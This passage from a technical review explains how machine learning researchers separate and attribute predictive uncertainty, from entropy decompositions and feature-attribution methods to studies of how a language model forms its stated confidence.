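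In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) asked a model each question ten times and measured how much the answers varied. When they varied widely, a second model read all ten and labelled the source of uncertainty as "question ambiguity", "knowledge gaps" or "both". For instance, when asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, the first model sometimes answered Robert Borden and sometimes Arthur Meighen, and mentioned that Meighen replaced Borden in July. The answers differ because "in 1920" doesn't specify which part of the year, so the right code is "question ambiguity".

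To check the codes, Nan and colleagues clarified each question and asked it ten more times. The spread fell sharply for questions with the ambiguity code and changed little for those with the knowledge-gap code. Chance can't easily explain this difference. The researchers had picked questions with an unusually large spread, so some would have shown a smaller spread the second time by chance, but this would have affected both groups. However, a clarification might give away part of the answer, which could help more with some questions than with others.

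Knowing the type of uncertainty may also help a system predict its own mistakes. A model can be unsure because a question is vague, even when it has the relevant knowledge, so the same level of uncertainty may not mean the same risk of error. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that information about whether a question was ambiguous improved error prediction for every model, dataset and uncertainty measure in the study. All the questions were in English and came without supplied documents.

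### Splitting entropy into two parts

The most common way to separate the types of uncertainty uses an ensemble, a set of models trained for the same task. Developers often train one network several times from different random starting points. Each of the $N$ members gives its own probabilities $p_i$, and the ensemble's prediction is their average, $\bar{p}$. The entropy of the average then splits exactly into two terms:

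$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(p_i) + D$$

The first term is the average entropy of the members, and researchers usually read it as aleatoric uncertainty. The second, $D$, measures how far the members' predictions lie from their average. Researchers read this disagreement as epistemic uncertainty, because models that had learned enough from the data should agree. Here are two ensembles with two members each, answering a yes/no question:

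| Probability of "yes" from each member | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

Two ensembles can both predict 50% overall, one because every member predicts about 50%, and the other because its members have learned opposite answers and predict them with near certainty. Separating these two types of uncertainty uses the members' individual predictions, which the overall 50% doesn't include. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) cites a proof from the same year that nothing calculated from the overall probabilities alone can distinguish the two types.

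*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) further divides the disagreement among the classes, so an app could show which animals its ensemble members disagree about. But the basic split can only distinguish two groups of codes. "Poor image" and "ambiguous picture" usually both count as aleatoric, even though a user can fix a poor image by taking another photo and may not be able to fix an ambiguous one.

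### Do the two terms measure what their names suggest?

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that the disagreement term measures conflict rather than ignorance. Suppose a learner has no information about a yes/no question, so every probability of "yes" from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Its uncertainty ought to be almost entirely epistemic, but the formula attributes only 28% of it to disagreement. Disagreement is highest when half of the plausible models give "yes" a probability of 1 and the other half give it 0. A learner in that position has a good deal of information, since it has ruled out every probability in between. So in the animal app, if every member responds to a strange animal with 0.5, the disagreement is zero and the app will show "ambiguous picture".

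The two terms also limit each other, because their total can't exceed 0.693 for a yes/no question. If the average entropy is 0.693, the disagreement must be zero. A photo can be ambiguous and also show an unfamiliar animal, but the two terms can't both be at their maximum.

Wimmer and colleagues then tested the split on trained models. They shrank images, in some cases to 3 × 3 pixels, and found that the aleatoric estimate generally rose, as it should. The epistemic estimate mostly stayed close to zero, though they had expected it to rise somewhat. They also trained models to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then showed them near-squares, which should raise aleatoric uncertainty, and random polygons, which should raise epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble behaved roughly as expected on the near-squares, but the polygons raised both of its estimates. With a different method, which derives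 a range of plausible models from a single trained network, nearly all the increase was in the epistemic estimate for both kinds of shape, which is correct only for the polygons.

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, applied the split to twelve methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. For every method, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99. With correlations this high, codes for "ambiguous" and "unfamiliar" would tend to appear on the same photos.

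De Jong and colleagues reply that a high correlation isn't evidence of failure. If ambiguous photos tend to be unfamiliar, the two true uncertainties are correlated, so accurate estimates of them must be too. Mucsányi and colleagues had considered this and found that ambiguous images were rarer in ImageNet's training data, but they calculated that this could account for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found two separate estimators, one meant for each type of uncertainty, with a correlation of only 0.15.

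Neither figure settles the dispute. To calculate the 0.45, Mucsányi and colleagues compared disagreement among human labelers with the models' own epistemic estimates, and the quality of those estimates is what is in dispute. The 0.15 correlation between the two estimators could be low simply because one of them is poor. The epistemic estimator was the best at detecting distorted images, but its training had included distortions of the same kind and severity, and its advantage disappeared when the distortions were one level more severe. The aleatoric estimates from almost all the methods tested had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with human disagreement.

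Two other studies rely on correlations. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) reports rank correlations of up to 0.91 between the two estimates. The correlations fell as the researchers removed the cases with the highest total uncertainty, which they take as a sign that the models had learned to tell the types apart. But removing cases where the sum of two numbers is large tends to lower their correlation anyway. In *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025), a study of object tracking, the correlation was only 0.048 on one video. Separate estimates could have a correlation that low, but so would two columns of random numbers. The study has better evidence for its aleatoric estimate, which was higher for detections with larger errors.

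### Changing one type at a time

De Jong and colleagues used a better test, which was to change one type of uncertainty and see which estimate moved. Training on less data should raise epistemic uncertainty and leave aleatoric uncertainty alone. Randomly swapping some of the training labels should do the reverse. They measured how strongly each estimate correlated with the loss of accuracy that each change caused. These are the sizes of the correlations, ignoring their signs, for an ensemble that they trained on ImageNet from scratch:

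| Change | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| More label noise | 0.999 (ideally 1) | 0.015 (ideally 0) |
| Less training data | 0.947 (ideally 0) | 0.974 (ideally 1) |

The epistemic estimate behaved almost exactly as it should. The aleatoric estimate responded to both changes, so a code for "ambiguous picture" based on it could appear or disappear depending on how much data the developers had. In this setting, the split supports a code for "unfamiliar" much better than one for "ambiguous".

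The good result for the epistemic estimate may not carry over to other models. De Jong and colleagues also took an ensemble already trained on ImageNet and adapted it to a smaller set of images, which is a common way to build a classifier. Both unwanted correlations then exceeded 0.9. The direction of the error can also change. With more training data, the aleatoric estimate rose in their ensemble trained from scratch on the smaller set but fell in the adapted one. They also warn that their test covers averages over whole datasets. A reason code applies to one photo, and an estimate could be right on average but wrong about many individual photos.

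Another problem is that a small ensemble can't produce certain combinations of the two estimates, as Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*. Suppose one of two members is certain of "yes" and the other gives it a 99% probability. The total entropy is 0.031, of which 0.028 is average entropy and 0.003 is disagreement. No two members with the same average prediction could disagree more, so disagreement can make up at most 11% of the total. With ten members and the same average prediction, the limit rises to about 37%.

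So when an ensemble is very confident, the aleatoric estimate must be larger than the epistemic one. Bigger networks tend to be more confident, and in Christensen and colleagues' experiments the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20% for the largest. They think this limit explains only part of the fall. Still, an app that chose its code by the larger estimate would show "ambiguous picture" more often as its developers moved to bigger networks, even if the photos stayed the same. This finding also weakens one piece of evidence from the object-tracking study, which treated a fall in the epistemic estimate with model size as a sign that the estimate was valid.

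Some researchers train a separate output for each type of uncertainty instead of splitting a single quantity. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes a text classifier with an ensemble for epistemic uncertainty and another output trained for aleatoric uncertainty. Removing the aleatoric output lowered the correlation between the aleatoric estimate and its target from 0.785 to 0.356 but didn't change the epistemic correlation. This shows that the two parts work independently, but not that both work well, since the epistemic correlation was only about 0.285 in both cases.

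*Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* takes a similar approach. It trains the aleatoric output on a measure of ambiguity from outside the model, and the epistemic output on the errors that remain after subtracting the part due to ambiguity. It proves that the two estimates become uncorrelated as training goes on if the model's limitations are unrelated to the ambiguity of the data. But on ImageNet they seem to be related, because ambiguous images were rarer in training. Many datasets also lack the measure of ambiguity the method needs, such as labels from several people for each case.

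### Planting a known cause

A developer can avoid much of this dispute by testing the codes directly. Suppose the animal app has three codes, "poor image", "unfamiliar animal" and "ambiguous picture", and shows one whenever its confidence is below 0.60. The figures in this test are invented.

The developer starts with sharp photos that the app identifies with high confidence, blurs 100 of them and leaves another 100 alone. To these the developer adds 100 sharp photos of species that weren't in the training data, and 100 photos that each show two known species side by side. The training data should include some blurred photos, because otherwise blur is unfamiliar as well as bad for image quality, and two codes would be right. The unblurred photos should also go through the same editing software, in case saving the file again affects the app. The developer then counts the codes:

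| Planted cause | "Poor image" | "Unfamiliar animal" | "Ambiguous picture" | No code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 82 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Unseen species | 6 | 48 | 38 | 8 |
| Two species | 3 | 7 | 84 | 6 |
| None | 2 | 3 | 5 | 90 |

The most common mistake is giving an unseen species the code "ambiguous picture", which happened 38 times. An app that relied on ensemble disagreement could easily produce this pattern, because the ensemble's members may all give similar, spread-out probabilities for an unfamiliar animal. The app gives the code to 84 of the 100 ambiguous pictures, but shows it 136 times in all, so the code is right 62% of the time. In actual use, this figure would depend on what people photograph. If they photographed unseen species three times as often as two species together, the code would appear on 114 photos of unseen species for every 84 truly ambiguous photos.

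This table shows whether the codes match what is in the photos. To find out whether they also explain the app's confidence in ordinary use, the developer collects photos from users that received a code, removes the cause that the code names, and compares the result with a control change that leaves the cause in place:

- For "poor image", the developer swaps in a sharp photo from the same burst of shots. The control is another blurred photo from that burst.
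- For "unfamiliar animal", the developer retrains the app with 50 labeled photos of the species. The control is retraining with 50 more photos of species it already knows.
- For "ambiguous picture", the developer paints out the second animal. The control is painting out an equal area of background.

The controls are necessary because the app showed a code only when its confidence was low. Some of those low values are partly bad luck, and almost any change would raise them a little. The average confidence might come out like this:

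| Code | Before | Cause removed | Control change | Extra gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Poor image" | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| "Unfamiliar animal" | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| "Ambiguous picture" | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

Removing the blur raised confidence by 0.25 more than the control did, so blur was lowering it, at least on average. "Ambiguous picture" did well in the first table but fails this test. Perhaps users mostly photograph two animals together from far away, and the app is unsure because the animals are small. Painting out one animal leaves the other just as small, so the confidence hardly changes. The code is true of these photos but isn't the reason for the low confidence, and the developer would have to add a code for distance before the app could give the right reason.

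## Which parts of the input made the model unsure?

A reason code like "poor image" applies to a whole photo. To find out which parts made the model unsure, researchers use an uncertainty attribution, which gives each part a separate score.

The simplest method is to delete one part of the input at a time and measure how the confidence changes. Chen, Du and Ji (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Looking Back at Model Explanations*, tried this on text. In one example, a model labels a review "positive" with 69% confidence, and deleting the words "dreadful" and "hard" raises the confidence to 93%. They then deleted the five or ten lowest-scoring words from 1,000 test texts per dataset, and the confidence generally rose. This was partly guaranteed, because they had chosen the words by how much the confidence rose without them.

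In most kinds of input, a value can't simply be deleted the way a word can be deleted from a text. Every pixel in a photo must have some color, and a loan application must have some figure for income, so the original value has to be replaced. The methods below differ partly in what they replace it with.

### Finding a similar input on which the model is surer

In *Getting a CLUE*, Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) present counterfactual CLUE (unrelated to fact-checking CLUE), a method that looks for the smallest realistic change to an input that would make the model sure. They designed it for Bayesian neural networks, which average their predictions over many plausible settings of the network's weights.

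Changing the pixels directly doesn't work well. If a program nudges every pixel of an ambiguous digit in the direction that lowers the entropy, it can end up with a noisy image that the classifier is sure about for no visible reason. Counterfactual CLUE avoids this with a second model, a variational autoencoder. The autoencoder's encoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers $z$, and its decoder turns such a list back into an input. Because the autoencoder learned from ordinary examples, its decoder mostly produces inputs that resemble them. The method searches for the $z$ that minimizes

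$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \mathcal{H}\bigl(y \mid \mu_\theta(x \mid z)\bigr) + d\bigl(\mu_\theta(x \mid z),\, x_0\bigr)$$

where $x_0$ is the original input, $\mu_\theta(x \mid z)$ is the decoded one, $\mathcal{H}$ is the classifier's uncertainty about the decoded input, and $d$ is its distance from the original. In the main experiments, $d$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the features, multiplied by a weight $\lambda_x$. The steps are:

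1. Encode the original input to get a starting $z$.
2. Decode $z$ and run the classifier on the result.
3. Add the classifier's uncertainty to the distance from the original.
4. Move $z$ a little in the direction that lowers this sum, and repeat from step 2, at most 35 times.
5. Decode the final $z$ and show how it differs from the original.

The weight on distance affects the explanation. Suppose an image has an entropy of 0.65. One altered version has an entropy of 0.10 and a weighted distance of 0.30, for a total of 0.40, and another has an entropy of 0.05 and a weighted distance of 0.50, for a total of 0.55. The search selects the first because it has the lowest total. Doubling the weight raises the totals to 0.70 and 1.05. The original image, with an entropy of 0.65 and no distance, then has the lowest total, so the explanation would be to change nothing.

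The display also leaves out some changes. For tabular data, Antorán and colleagues show every change to a categorical feature but show changes to continuous features only if they are at least 15 percentile points. For images, they square the pixel differences and keep the original signs, which makes small differences fainter.

A counterfactual of this kind shows that the whole set of changes makes the classifier surer, but some of those changes may be unnecessary. An autoencoder that is too simple can cause this. It smooths away unusual details, so merely encoding and decoding an input makes the classifier surer, and the explanation highlights whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce. In a workshop version of the paper, the autoencoder for a criminal-reoffending dataset needed at least five numbers in $z$ for its copies to preserve the classifier's uncertainty about the originals. A developer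 can check for this problem by comparing the classifier's entropy on an input with its entropy on the autoencoder's copy.

Several different changes to the same input can also make the model surer. For one person in the reoffending data, changing prior convictions and the degree of the charge did so, as did changing sex and age range. Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021), in *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates*, searched from many starting points within a fixed distance of the original $z$ and found that many of the results were redundant. They added a term to the objective that rewards differences among the counterfactuals, so a user might see an ambiguous digit turned into both a clear 7 and a clear 9. Their faster method learns one shift of $z$ for a whole group of uncertain inputs. This is useful for auditing a model, but the shift may not fit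 a particular case.

### Dividing the uncertainty among the features

A counterfactual doesn't say how much of the uncertainty each feature accounts for. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, calculate this with the same averaging over orders that some researchers use for credit scores, with entropy in place of the score. If there are $d$ features and $v(S)$ is the entropy when only the features in the set $S$ are known, the contribution of feature $j$ is

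$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \,\not\ni\, j} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the change in entropy from learning feature $j$ when the features in $S$ are already known. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$.

Suppose a classifier answers a yes/no question from two features. The entropy of its prediction is 0.69 with neither feature, 0.40 with only the first, 0.60 with only the second, and 0.20 with both.

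| Order of learning | Change from the first feature | Change from the second feature |
|---|---|---|
| First, then second | 0.40 − 0.69 = −0.29 | 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20 |
| Second, then first | 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.40 | 0.60 − 0.69 = −0.09 |
| Average | −0.345 | −0.145 |

The contributions add up to −0.49, the whole fall in entropy from 0.69 to 0.20. With its sign reversed, each contribution is the information about the answer that the model gained from a feature's value. For the first feature, this was 0.345 nats, averaged over the two orders. A contribution can also be positive. If a new test result lowers the probability of a diagnosis from 95% to 60%, the entropy rises from 0.20 to 0.67, so that result is a reason for the model's uncertainty.

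In the two-feature example, however, both contributions are negative, and neither feature gets any of the remaining 0.20. The contributions explain why the model wasn't more unsure, rather than why it was still unsure. Watson and colleagues use a second version in all their experiments that comes closer to answering the question. Here $v(S)$ is the full model's average entropy when the features in $S$ keep their values and the others take various plausible values. The contributions then add up to the entropy in this case minus the average entropy over all cases.

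The two versions can give completely different results because, as with credit scores, the reason depends on what the input is compared with. If a model's answer copies one yes/no feature, and both values are equally common, the first version gives that feature a contribution of −0.69 because without it, both answers are equally likely. The second gives it zero because the model is certain about every complete input, including this one.

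Both versions are hard to calculate. With 40 features there are over 500 billion sets $S$, so programs use only a sample of them. The very small and very large sets have the most weight, so a program that chooses those first can cover half of the total weight with about 0.1% of the sets, but covering 90% takes more than half of the sets. The program also has to fill in values for the unknown features. In a simulation where Watson and colleagues knew the correct contributions, using values that fit the known features tended to work better when the features were correlated.

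### Why a feature can matter for the answer and not for the confidence

Watson and colleagues give an example with two features, $X$ and $Z$, that each lie between 0 and 1. The outcome follows a normal distribution with mean $X$ and standard deviation $Z$. If $X$ is 0.5, the best prediction is 0.5 whatever $Z$ is. But when $Z$ is 0.1, 95% of outcomes fall between about 0.3 and 0.7, and when $Z$ is 0.9, they fall between about −1.3 and 2.3. An ordinary explanation attributes the prediction entirely to $X$, while an explanation of the uncertainty should attribute the uncertainty entirely to $Z$.

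In one simulation, five of ten features affected only the average outcome and the other five affected only its variance. One model was trained to predict the outcome and another to predict the size of the first model's errors. In each model, the contributions of the five irrelevant features clustered around zero. So the method can separate the two kinds of feature when they are distinct, but in real data they may not be. *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (2026) describes a network that corrects gyroscope readings and estimates the variance of its own correction. The y-axis gyroscope had the highest attribution for both outputs.

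In a two-class classifier, the answer and the confidence come from one probability, so explaining one mostly explains the other. A feature's effects on the two can still have different signs. Two features may both support "yes", but one that raises its probability from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the entropy, while one that raises it from 0.5 to 0.8 decreases the entropy.

Chen and colleagues treat words that count against the predicted label as the causes of uncertainty. This is correct for a classifier whose confidence is the probability of its predicted label. Using this approach, they found that "not" and "no" were prominent among the words that lowered confidence, but not among those that supported either label. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) object to this assumption as a general rule. Their example is a model that predicts house prices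 mainly from size. If a house is far larger than any in the training data, its size both raises the predicted price and makes the prediction uncertain. The objection seems right for predictions of a number, where the spread can change independently of the estimate.

### Gradients, paths and ensembles

A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when one feature changes slightly. Uncertainty sensitivity analysis, which Antorán and colleagues use as a baseline, takes the gradient of the uncertainty with respect to each feature, ignores its sign, and averages it over $N$ test inputs:

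$$I_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{H}(y_n \mid x_n)}{\partial x_{n,i}}\right|$$

The method works for any uncertainty measure with a gradient, but it explains only how the uncertainty would respond to a tiny change in the input. For a two-class model, entropy peaks when both classes have a probability of 0.5. The gradient is zero at that peak, so every feature gets a score of zero when the model is most unsure.

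Path methods avoid this by adding up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one. The best known is integrated gradients, which uses a straight path. When it is applied to entropy, the score for pixel $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i^0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial H\bigl(x^0 + \alpha(x - x^0)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $x^0$ is the reference. The scores add up to the difference in entropy between the two images. If the reference is all black, as it often is, black pixels always get zero because they don't differ from it. Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, instead use an autoencoder to find a similar image that the model puts in the same class with almost no uncertainty. The scores then account for nearly all the entropy. The path also runs through the autoencoder's compressed space, so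 the images along it stay realistic. The same method can explain the aleatoric or epistemic part of the entropy, with all the doubts about whether those estimates deserve their names.

Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, explain the variance among the predictions of an ensemble. They make an ordinary attribution for each member and see how the attributions vary across members. If a member's attributions $e_1, \dots, e_d$ add up to its prediction (apart from a constant), then

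$$\text{Var}(\hat{y}) = \sum_{i}\text{Var}(e_i) + \sum_{i \neq j}\text{Cov}(e_i, e_j)$$

The first sum covers single features and the second covers pairs, which can matter a lot. Suppose one member gives feature A +3 and feature B −3, and another gives them −3 and +3. Both predict the same total, so the variance of the prediction is zero. But each feature's attributions have a variance of 9, so a display that showed only single features would mark both as sources of disagreement even though the predictions agree.

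Other methods explain a network's own estimate of the noise in the data. Schiller and colleagues describe a method by Iversen and colleagues that adds a variance output to a trained network and applies ordinary attribution methods to that output. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) estimates uncertainty by adding up the errors made in reconstructing each feature of a patient's record, and uses the same errors as the explanation. These reasons must match the estimate, much as in GRADE, but the estimate may still be poor.

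*A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) lists more quantities that researchers have divided among features with Shapley values, including the width of prediction intervals and the size of a model's errors. Two attributions can therefore mark different features and both be correct, because they explain different quantities.

### Removing the features that an explanation marks

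The usual check on an uncertainty attribution is feature flipping. The tester replaces features with neutral values one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and measures the uncertainty after each replacement. If the attribution is faithful, the uncertainty should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the uncertainty curve is better.

Perez and colleagues did this with images by blurring the pixels that supposedly contributed most to the entropy. The table shows the largest share of the entropy that each method had removed by an early point on the curve:

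| Method | Handwritten digits (5% point) | Smiles in photos of faces (10% point) |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual CLUE, as a map of pixel differences | 29% | 3% |
| Integrated gradients, ordinary reference | 51% | 9% |
| Integrated gradients, counterfactual reference | 87% | 22% |
| Path through the autoencoder's space | 87% | 39% |

A better reference was enough for digits, but faces also needed the more realistic path. The low figures for counterfactual CLUE are evidence against reading its pixel differences as scores, but not against its counterfactuals, because blurring a pixel isn't the change the method proposed.

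The main objection to feature flipping is that the altered inputs may be unlike anything in the training data. A half-blurred face, for example, is an unusual image, which can itself make the model unsure. Removing a real cause of uncertainty can therefore add a new one, and the curve may rise even though the attribution was right. Schiller and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of such tests.

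One response is to change the input more gently. Schiller and colleagues replace values in tabular data with ones drawn to fit the rest of the row. Perez and colleagues use the weakest blur that still makes the model as unsure as possible about a fully blurred image. When they used a much stronger blur, every method did worse, so the scores depend partly on the blur. A tester could also remove the same number of randomly chosen features as a control, as in the tests of reason codes. If both sets of changes make the input equally strange, the difference between the two curves is better evidence than either curve alone.

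Antorán and colleagues used a more elaborate test. They trained a generative model on a real dataset and treated it as the source of all data, so that they could calculate the true ambiguity of any input. They trained the classifier and the autoencoder on artificial data from this source, made counterfactuals, and then used the source to check whether each altered input was really less ambiguous. For epistemic uncertainty, they checked whether the classifier's errors fell. A change that merely exploits a quirk of the classifier fails this test.

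One test compared counterfactual CLUE with a single step along the gradient and with U-FIDO, which replaces a few chosen features with their expected values. The score balanced the uncertainty removed against the size of the change. In ten comparisons, covering five datasets and two types of uncertainty, counterfactual CLUE and U-FIDO each scored best in four, the gradient step won one, and one was a tie. U-FIDO won both comparisons on the dataset with four features, and counterfactual CLUE won both on digit images with 784 pixels. But this test rewards explanations for matching the data, so an explanation that faithfully revealed a quirk of the classifier as the source of its uncertainty would score badly.

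### Five criteria that disagree

Schiller and colleagues published a broader framework in March 2026. It has five criteria and eight scores:

| Criterion | How they measure it | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Feature flipping | Lower |
| Consistency | Recompute the attribution with different random seeds and compare the results, by cosine similarity and by rank correlation (two scores) | Higher |
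| Continuity | Change the input slightly, keep the versions with similar uncertainty, and find the largest relative change in the attribution for a given relative change in the input | Lower |
| Compactness | Calculate how evenly the attribution spreads over the features, as an entropy | Lower |
| Conveyance, by rank | Make one feature extreme and see whether it moves up the ranking | Higher |
| Conveyance, by approximation | Compare the attribution with a formula for how randomness in the network should affect it, by cosine similarity and by rank correlation (two scores) | Higher |

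All the attributions they tested use Bley and colleagues' approach, but only with the variances of single features. They got their ensembles by running one network many times with random neurons (dropout) or connections (dropconnect) switched off. They combined each of these with several ordinary attribution methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the prediction back through the network layer by layer. Input×Gradient multiplies each feature by its gradient. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on random variations of the input, and the version of SHAP they used estimates Shapley values from random samples. The approach assumes that the attribution methods don't add random noise of their own, so they expected SHAP and LIME to do badly and included them to see whether the scores would reflect this.

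These are the averages for a dataset of wines with 11 features, with dropout before the slash and dropconnect after it:

| Score | LRP | Integrated gradients | Input×Gradient | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature flipping ↓ | 1.115 / 0.898 | 1.119 / 0.891 | 1.124 / 0.897 | 1.219 / 0.941 | 1.209 / 0.947 |
| Consistency, cosine ↑ | 0.976 / 0.976 | 0.979 / 0.988 | 0.979 / 0.987 | 0.964 / 0.961 | 0.947 / 0.948 |
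| Consistency, rank ↑ | 0.961 / 0.965 | 0.967 / 0.975 | 0.966 / 0.974 | 0.005 / 0.014 | 0.128 / 0.115 |
| Continuity ↓ | 24.1 / 45.9 | 25.9 / 35.3 | 26.2 / 43.5 | 4.5 / 4.9 | 510.4 / 172.8 |
| Compactness ↓ | 1.722 / 1.689 | 1.704 / 1.624 | 1.695 / 1.567 | 2.378 / 2.375 | 2.356 / 2.357 |
| Conveyance, by rank ↑ | 0.715 / 0.715 | 0.719 / 0.695 | 0.719 / 0.702 | −0.498 / −0.501 | −2.012 / −2.011 |
| Conveyance, approximation, cosine ↑ | 0.873 / 0.987 | 0.916 / 0.994 | 0.711 / 0.993 | 0.626 / 0.622 | 0.682 / 0.729 |
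| Conveyance, approximation, rank ↑ | 0.875 / 0.976 | 0.899 / 0.983 | 0.689 / 0.983 | 0.041 / 0.003 | 0.156 / 0.119 |

SHAP and LIME score poorly on most measures, but the two measures of consistency give them very different results. The compactness scores suggest why. Both are close to $\ln 11$, or 2.40, the highest possible value for 11 features, so SHAP and LIME spread the attribution almost evenly. Two nearly even attributions have a high cosine similarity even if they rank the features in random order, in which case the most important feature would change from run to run. An attribution that is nearly even for every input would also change little from one input to the next, which may be why SHAP has the best continuity score.

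Of these tests, only feature flipping directly checks whether the marked features caused the uncertainty, and it barely separates the methods. With dropconnect, SHAP scores 0.941 and the best method 0.891, even though SHAP's ranking of the features is close to random from run to run. Dropconnect improves every method's feature-flipping score, but it also changes the uncertainty being explained, so the explanations themselves may not be better.

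The two forms of conveyance are almost unrelated. Across inputs, the correlation between them was never further from zero than about 0.11 for any method on the wine data. Schiller and colleagues see them as complementary, but each also has weaknesses of its own. The rank version sets a feature four standard deviations above its mean and assumes that it should then explain more of the uncertainty. If the network ignores that feature, a faithful attribution wouldn't change. (In a similar test, Watson and colleagues added noise to one feature in each of four datasets, and its contributions became large in both directions.)

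The rank score is also lopsided. A feature that moves from fourth place to first scores (4 − 1)/4, or 0.75, while one that falls from first to fourth scores −3. If the rankings before and after were both random, the average score for 11 features would be about −0.65. SHAP's −0.50 is close to that chance average, and only LIME's −2.01 suggests that extreme features systematically move down.

The approximation version uses the same attribution method on both sides of the comparison, so a method that consistently picks the wrong feature can still score well. Schiller and colleagues also applied dropconnect only to the network's last layer. If that layer computes a plain weighted sum, a gradient attribution changes in proportion to the weights, and the linear formula is exact. We would then expect scores of about 0.99 whether or not the attributions are faithful.

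They repeated the comparison on handwritten digits, using a gradient-based version of SHAP and leaving out LIME. The methods were much harder to tell apart. Feature flipping scores ranged from 0.745 to 0.749 with dropout and from 0.490 to 0.512 with dropconnect. The rank measure of consistency was 1.000 throughout, the cosine measure was at least 0.975, and the continuity scores were close to zero. Compactness ranged from 3.32 for LRP to 4.04 for SHAP. The rank version of conveyance was negative for every method, between −0.14 and −0.44. For Input×Gradient, the cosine score for the approximation was 0.083 with dropout and 0.993 with dropconnect.

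Schiller and colleagues also checked whether the methods ranked in the same order on different inputs. For feature flipping, the average rank correlation between inputs was 0.845 on wine but only 0.261 on digits. For the rank version of conveyance, it fell from 0.618 to 0.025, so on digits the choice of test images could easily determine which method ranks first. They used only two datasets and 100 test inputs in each of five rounds. They call for new tests of correctness. Combining the eight scores into one wouldn't replace such a test, because an attribution can be repeatable, stable and compact while marking a feature that had no effect on the model's uncertainty.

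## Where does a language model's stated confidence come from?

If you ask a language model how sure it is, it will write something like "highly likely" or "85", which is called verbal confidence. People use it partly because many commercial models don't reveal the probabilities behind their answers. But the number might not reflect an internal estimate. It could just be the kind of number that tends to follow such a question. The same doubt applies to a reason the model writes, but a number is easier to trace.

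A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each position, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The log-probability of an answer token is the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The model computes these probabilities through a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers, called an activation, at every position. A mechanism called attention carries information only from earlier positions to later ones, so an activation can't depend on tokens that come after it.

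### On request or in advance

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used this one-way rule to find out when a model computes its confidence. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model with 62 layers, on trivia questions. Gemma first answered each question. In a second run, it read the question, its answer, a line break, and an instruction to pick one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with "Confidence:", and Gemma's next token gave its choice.

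Suppose Gemma is asked what a hare's nest is called and answers "form". It might compute its confidence only at the final colon, from the question and the answer. Or it might compute it as soon as the answer ends, store it at the line break, and retrieve it at the colon. The request for a rating comes after the line break, so if the activation there already contains the confidence, Gemma computed it before it processed the request.

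Kumaran and colleagues also asked whether the stated confidence just repeats the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens or comes from a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. If it only repeated the log-probabilities, it couldn't reveal the model's mistakes, because whatever led the model to choose a wrong answer would also make its confidence in that answer high.

### Changing the activations

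To steer Gemma, the researchers took 25 answers that it had rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it had rated "No chance", and subtracted the average activation of the second group from that of the first. All 50 answers were correct, so the difference reflects confidence rather than correctness. Adding this difference to the activation at the line break raised Gemma's stated confidence, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Steering was most effective in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the final colon, which suggests that the information reaches the line break first. Steering the token immediately after the line break had no effect.

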